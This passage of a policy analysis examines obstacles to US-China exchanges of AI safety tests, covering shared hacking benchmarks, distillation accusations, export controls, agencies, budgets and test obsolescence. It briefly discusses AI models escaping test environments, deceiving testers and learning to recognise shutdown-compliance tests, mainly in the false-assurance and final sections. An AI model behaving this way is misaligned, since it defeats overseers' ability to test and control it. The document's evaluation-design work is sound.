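Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. Chan considers a grand bargain or "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" very unlikely for the foreseeable future. AI also lacks a unit that negotiators could count the way they count weapons. United Daily News reports that after the Shenzhen summit Trump described how hard it is for a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons to offer to give up half. Both sides in such a negotiation know what half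 means, but an AI model can be copied in minutes and its score depends on who tests it and how. A parallel test would reduce the scoring problem without requiring either country to give up a model.

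## What stands in the way?

A parallel test on 300 harmless science questions would be safe because it would reveal so little. The two governments would learn much more about risk from a test of hacking or weapons skills, but sharing such a test could help a rival build a more dangerous model. It is also unclear who would sign an agreement or run the tests, and companies don't give either government all the information an exchange would need.

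### A good test can help a rival

A test of a dangerous capability consists of tasks and a way of scoring them, and a developer can use both for training. Suppose the United States gave China 500 hacking tasks and a program that checks whether each attack worked. A Chinese developer could have its model try every task 100 times, train it on the attempts that succeeded, and repeat the process. Even without training, the developer would learn where its model is weak.

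How much a rival gains depends on what it receives:

| What one side shares | What a competitor could gain |
|---|---|
| A closed model's score | An idea of how far ahead the other side is |
| The procedure without the questions | Better methods for its own tests |
| Harmless questions | A small amount of ordinary training data |
| Dangerous tasks with automatic scoring | A training ground for that capability |
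| A closed model's transcripts | Material for copying the model |

Some former American officials argue that talks would also help the United States compete. Jeannette Chu, formerly the export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talks show Washington where China is going with AI and where it is vulnerable (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to avoid revealing China's weaknesses in any exchange.

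Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that an incident channel doesn't require trust first, only an acknowledgement that the US and China are both vulnerable. An example of such vulnerability came a month later, on 22 October, when governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

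Shared vulnerability is a good reason for governments to exchange procedures, harmless questions and perhaps scores, but a much weaker reason to hand over hacking tasks with automatic scoring, because the recipient could train models on them in secret.

### The copying accusations

On 8 September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Distillation is a normal technique, but American companies' terms of use forbid outsiders from using it to copy their models. In a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since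 late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They claim, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

China rejected the accusation as "groundless". Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy, called it a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

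The agencies' account has at least one problem with dates. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, and the mistake doesn't show that the accusation is false, but it makes the accusation easier to dismiss. Copying also happens outside China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

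The agencies' advice to American companies could also make tests of closed models unreliable. They recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A Chinese laboratory testing an American model through the public service could easily arouse that suspicion. In the Network's agent exercise, one model could use up to 2.5 million tokens in each attempt at a hacking task. At that limit, ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks could take a billion tokens. If the company then altered the model's answers, nobody could reproduce the laboratory's score, and the laboratory wouldn't know why.

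A company could prevent this by exempting the laboratory's account, but it would have to let a Chinese laboratory collect large amounts of its model's output, which the agencies would presumably oppose. The dispute over copying is therefore a serious obstacle to testing closed models. It hardly affects tests of open-weight models, since each side can generate as many transcripts as it likes.

### Export controls in China's list of AI risks

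American restrictions also affect hardware and government purchasing. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department said it would review licences for certain advanced chip exports to China case by case. In October the Department of Energy reported an order for federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes both measures and quotes the Chinese analyst Chen Jing, who warns that chip controls could raise costs and fragment supply chains.

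Framework 3.0 treats such restrictions as an AI safety risk. TC260 writes in section 2.1.4(c) of the official Chinese text that certain countries use "unilateral coercive measures", such as technology monopolies and export controls, to create barriers to development and maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain. It warns that this could interrupt supplies of chips, software, tools and services. The text doesn't name the United States.

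TC260 lists this clause under the "inherent" risks of AI, in the same chapter as the risk of models deceiving their testers. It describes inherent risks as technical defects or weaknesses in models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and their environment. A foreign government's refusal to sell chips doesn't fit that description well. The classification lets a Chinese negotiator cite an official safety document when raising export controls in a meeting about AI safety. OhmyNews reports that an appendix on trustworthy AI also includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

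The clause need not block an exchange of tests, because the framework is voluntary guidance, the clause is one entry in a long list, and many other entries describe dangers that American testers also study. The two governments can discuss chips elsewhere in their trade negotiations. But the AI dialogue is part of the same negotiations, so either side could offer or withhold cooperation on testing to gain something else, and a dispute over chips could stop a technical exchange that was going well.

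### Who would sign, and who would run the tests?

Bessent and He lead the dialogue, so they are the most likely to sign an agreement. Neither runs a testing laboratory, and the responsibilities of the officials under them don't match.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Lead the talks | Treasury Secretary Bessent | Vice-Premier He |
| Write testing guidance | NIST, including CAISI | TC260, under the CAC's guidance |
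| Run a government test | CAISI | No single designated body |
| Make a developer hand over a closed model | Nobody at federal level | The CAC or another ministry, probably |

According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, China has no specialised central body like CAISI. The CAC, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency and the science ministry all supervise parts of AI. Some of these agencies lack technical skills, and many of the most experienced experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models.

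The China AI Safety & Development Association could fill part of this gap. It at least gives foreign safety institutes a counterpart to contact, and its members could help design a protocol and run it on an open-weight model. But the association can't make a company cooperate, and nothing suggests that its results would bind a ministry. The simplest solution would be for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to nominate one of the member institutions and confirm that the institution's result counts as China's.

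The responsible institution is clearer on the American side, but its chain of command is unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a year in which one CAISI director lost the job within days of being hired and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also acts as CAISI's director. According to two former officials, the White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally.

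CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior CAISI officials will answer to the White House science director and the national cyber director. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and an under secretary of war, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

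Moving the testers closer to the White House could help talks with China, since an official who works near the president can make commitments that a laboratory director can't. It could also make the results less credible, because Chinese officials might doubt that the White House would release a finding that embarrassed an American company.

Adding to this problem, an exchange of results would require CAISI to give Beijing information that it no longer gives the American public. The administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The Associated Press reports that CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August.

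### How much do the budgets matter?

Lee and Hedlin put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million and the British institute's at nearly $90 million. But Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and the Associated Press also gives $10 million. The British figure is consistent with the £66 million a year reported in Mint's *The UK has already built the watchdog*. The British institute therefore has six to nine times as much money as CAISI, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

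The funding gap may grow. In October the British government announced another £120 million for its institute. The bill that a House committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but then withdrew it.

A first parallel test would cost little. Five runs of 300 questions produce 1,500 answers, or 15 million tokens if each answer takes 10,000. DeepSeek charges $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, according to Global Times, so the test would cost about $60. Even the billion tokens for Cybench would cost less than $4,000.

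The weekly meetings in the Network's pilot showed that staff are scarcer than money. A small budget would be a much bigger obstacle if the two governments wanted to write new hacking tests, build secure facilities or keep repeating the exercise, but it doesn't explain why they haven't begun.

### What companies don't tell governments

A government can share only what it knows. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The White House accord doesn't require such reports or set deadlines for them. The Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for companies to report incidents, but it isn't a regulator.

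The US government probably learns more in practice than the law guarantees. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes the administration's review of new models as "nominally" voluntary. Officials can learn a lot about one model from such a review, but China could not rely on receiving the same information about the next one.

The Chinese government has more power over companies, but that doesn't guarantee it gets the right information. The file a company submits for a chatbot shows how often the model produces banned content but not how well it can hack. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, according to Lee and Hedlin, who think China will eventually have to require internal safety teams and tests before release.

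Secrecy law may prevent a government from sharing information even when it has it. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid sharing an undisclosed software vulnerability with any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. If a model found a new flaw in real software during a Chinese laboratory's hacking test, the laboratory might not be allowed to send the transcript to CAISI. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority. CAISI can also test models in classified settings, and it could not simply pass those results to China.

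The two governments can avoid part of this problem by exchanging less information. Reporting that a model solved 12 of 40 tasks reveals much less than sharing the transcripts, but it also gives the other side less to check. Tests of open-weight models on invented tasks may involve no secrets.

Closed models are harder, and the remedies depend on domestic law. Lee and Hedlin want the United States to make testing mandatory and to have auditors chosen and paid by an industry body or a public agency, so that auditors don't depend on the company they inspect. For China, they suggest building on a scheme from Z.ai and Concordia AI that sorts models into three zones:

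- Green: the developer can safely release the model in full.
- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages, gives access to approved researchers, or offers it only online while testing continues.
- Red: the developer suspends the release until a review is complete.

If Chinese developers reported each model's zone and the tests behind it to the CAC, the government would have something definite to share. So far this is only a possible template. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the planned alert system also lacks private-sector involvement, although companies would usually be the first to know when something goes wrong.

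### The Network or the United Nations?

China could also join the Network, which already has experience comparing tests and whose members often test Chinese models. Chinese reviewers could have improved the Mandarin and Cantonese parts of its multilingual exercise. The Network's first guidance document is public, so membership would give China few methods it can't already read.

The main argument against admitting China is that it could make the Network less useful to its present members. They haven't settled how much to share with each other, and if China joined, they would probably stop discussing their most sensitive tests of models' hacking and weapons capabilities there. Consensus would also take longer, especially if China wanted to test political content. Washington would be reluctant to admit China too, since NIST has told CAISI to assess "adversary" systems and China is the main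 adversary it has in mind.

Full membership therefore looks premature, but China could join one exercise as a guest. Participation already varies between the Network's exercises, and the United States stayed out of the test of agents. A multilingual test of open-weight models would suit this best, because the members could keep their other work separate. Britain could make the first approach. It coordinates the Network, and its institute keeps it in touch with both Washington and Beijing, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026).

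China might not accept an invitation to join a group that other countries designed. Its foreign ministry, which prefers the United Nations, says that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own", according to ETV Bharat.

Negotiating through the United Nations would give a voice to countries that use AI but don't build leading models, but it would also bring many governments without testing laboratories into a technical negotiation. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a report from an American national laboratory, found that American and Chinese policy statements differ on the UN's role and on the values AI governance should reflect. It also found early signs that the Trump administration preferred to avoid multilateral governance.

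This dispute matters for global rules but much less for a parallel test, which needs only two laboratories. The laboratories could publish the protocol afterwards for the Network, the UN or anyone else to use.

### How people could misuse a shared result

A company whose model did well could advertise that the model had passed "the US-China safety test", even if the test contained only science questions. Readers often miss such distinctions, as news sites did when they compared GPT-6 Astra's score with one from a different harness. The two governments could reduce the problem by publishing a short statement of what the test measured and refusing to call any result a pass. Regulators could also act against misleading advertisements, as the Federal Trade Commission already does.

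A government could also use test results to keep out foreign products. For example, it could require every model to score at least 80 per cent on a test whose questions favour its own companies' models. Publishing the protocol would help other countries expose the bias, but it wouldn't force the government to change the rule. Still, governments can restrict trade without a shared test. The order against DeepSeek cited supply-chain and data-security risks, so refusing to develop common tests wouldn't have prevented it.

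False assurance is the hardest of these problems to fix. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment once in 1,000 runs on average. A test of 300 runs would miss this about three times in four, so both governments could easily report that they found no escapes. If users then gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it would escape about 1,000 times a day. Another 300 runs at a second laboratory would help a little, but the two laboratories together would still miss the fault 55 per cent of the time.

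The test report should give the highest escape rate that the test could plausibly have missed. After 600 runs without an escape, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is about 0.5 per cent, or one in 200, which sounds much less reassuring than "no escapes found". This limit applies only to the tested version under the tested conditions, so the result should lapse when the developer changes the model.

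### Can agreement keep up with the models?

The leading models may exhaust a test before two governments agree to use it. CAISI's capability scale gives a rough idea of the speed. In the half-year between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the best models gained about 200 points, enough to triple the odds of solving a task. If the best models continued to gain that much every six months, and all tasks in a test were equally hard, a test on which they first scored 10 per cent would develop like this, with $t$ in months:

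$$\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \frac{1}{9} \times 3^{t/6}$$

The score $p(t)$ would be 25 per cent after six months, 50 after a year, 75 after 18 months and 90 after two years. Tasks in a real test vary in difficulty, so scores would rise more gradually. But some tests stop being useful sooner, as OpenAI's rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Diplomacy has been slower than this. The next official exchange on AI came 28 months after the Geneva meeting. At the pace in the formula, models' scores on a test would have risen from 10 per cent at the first meeting to 95 per cent by the second. Technical bodies are faster, but the Network needed seven months to get from its San Diego consensus to guidance on the simplest kind of evaluation.

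The two governments could solve much of this by agreeing on a procedure for replacing questions instead of a fixed set. Each year, for instance, the laboratories could keep 50 secret questions from the old test and add 250 harder ones, with each side writing half of the new questions. They would test several models on all 300 questions and use the old ones to put the new ones on the same difficulty scale, as schools do when they change examination papers. If the old questions leaked, models would appear to improve more than they had, so the laboratories would also have to check whether scores on those questions rose unusually fast.

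Some parts of a protocol stay useful much longer than its questions. Laboratories will still need to repeat runs, keep logs and commit to their results in advance when models are far more capable. A test of whether a model obeys a command to stop also doesn't become too easy in the way a mathematics test does, though models may learn to recognise it.

Whether the test keeps up with new models depends mainly on who has to approve changes to it. The test can change every few months if the leaders approve the procedure once and let the laboratories replace the questions. If each new set of questions has to wait for the next meeting between Bessent and He, it will probably be out of date by the time the two officials sign.
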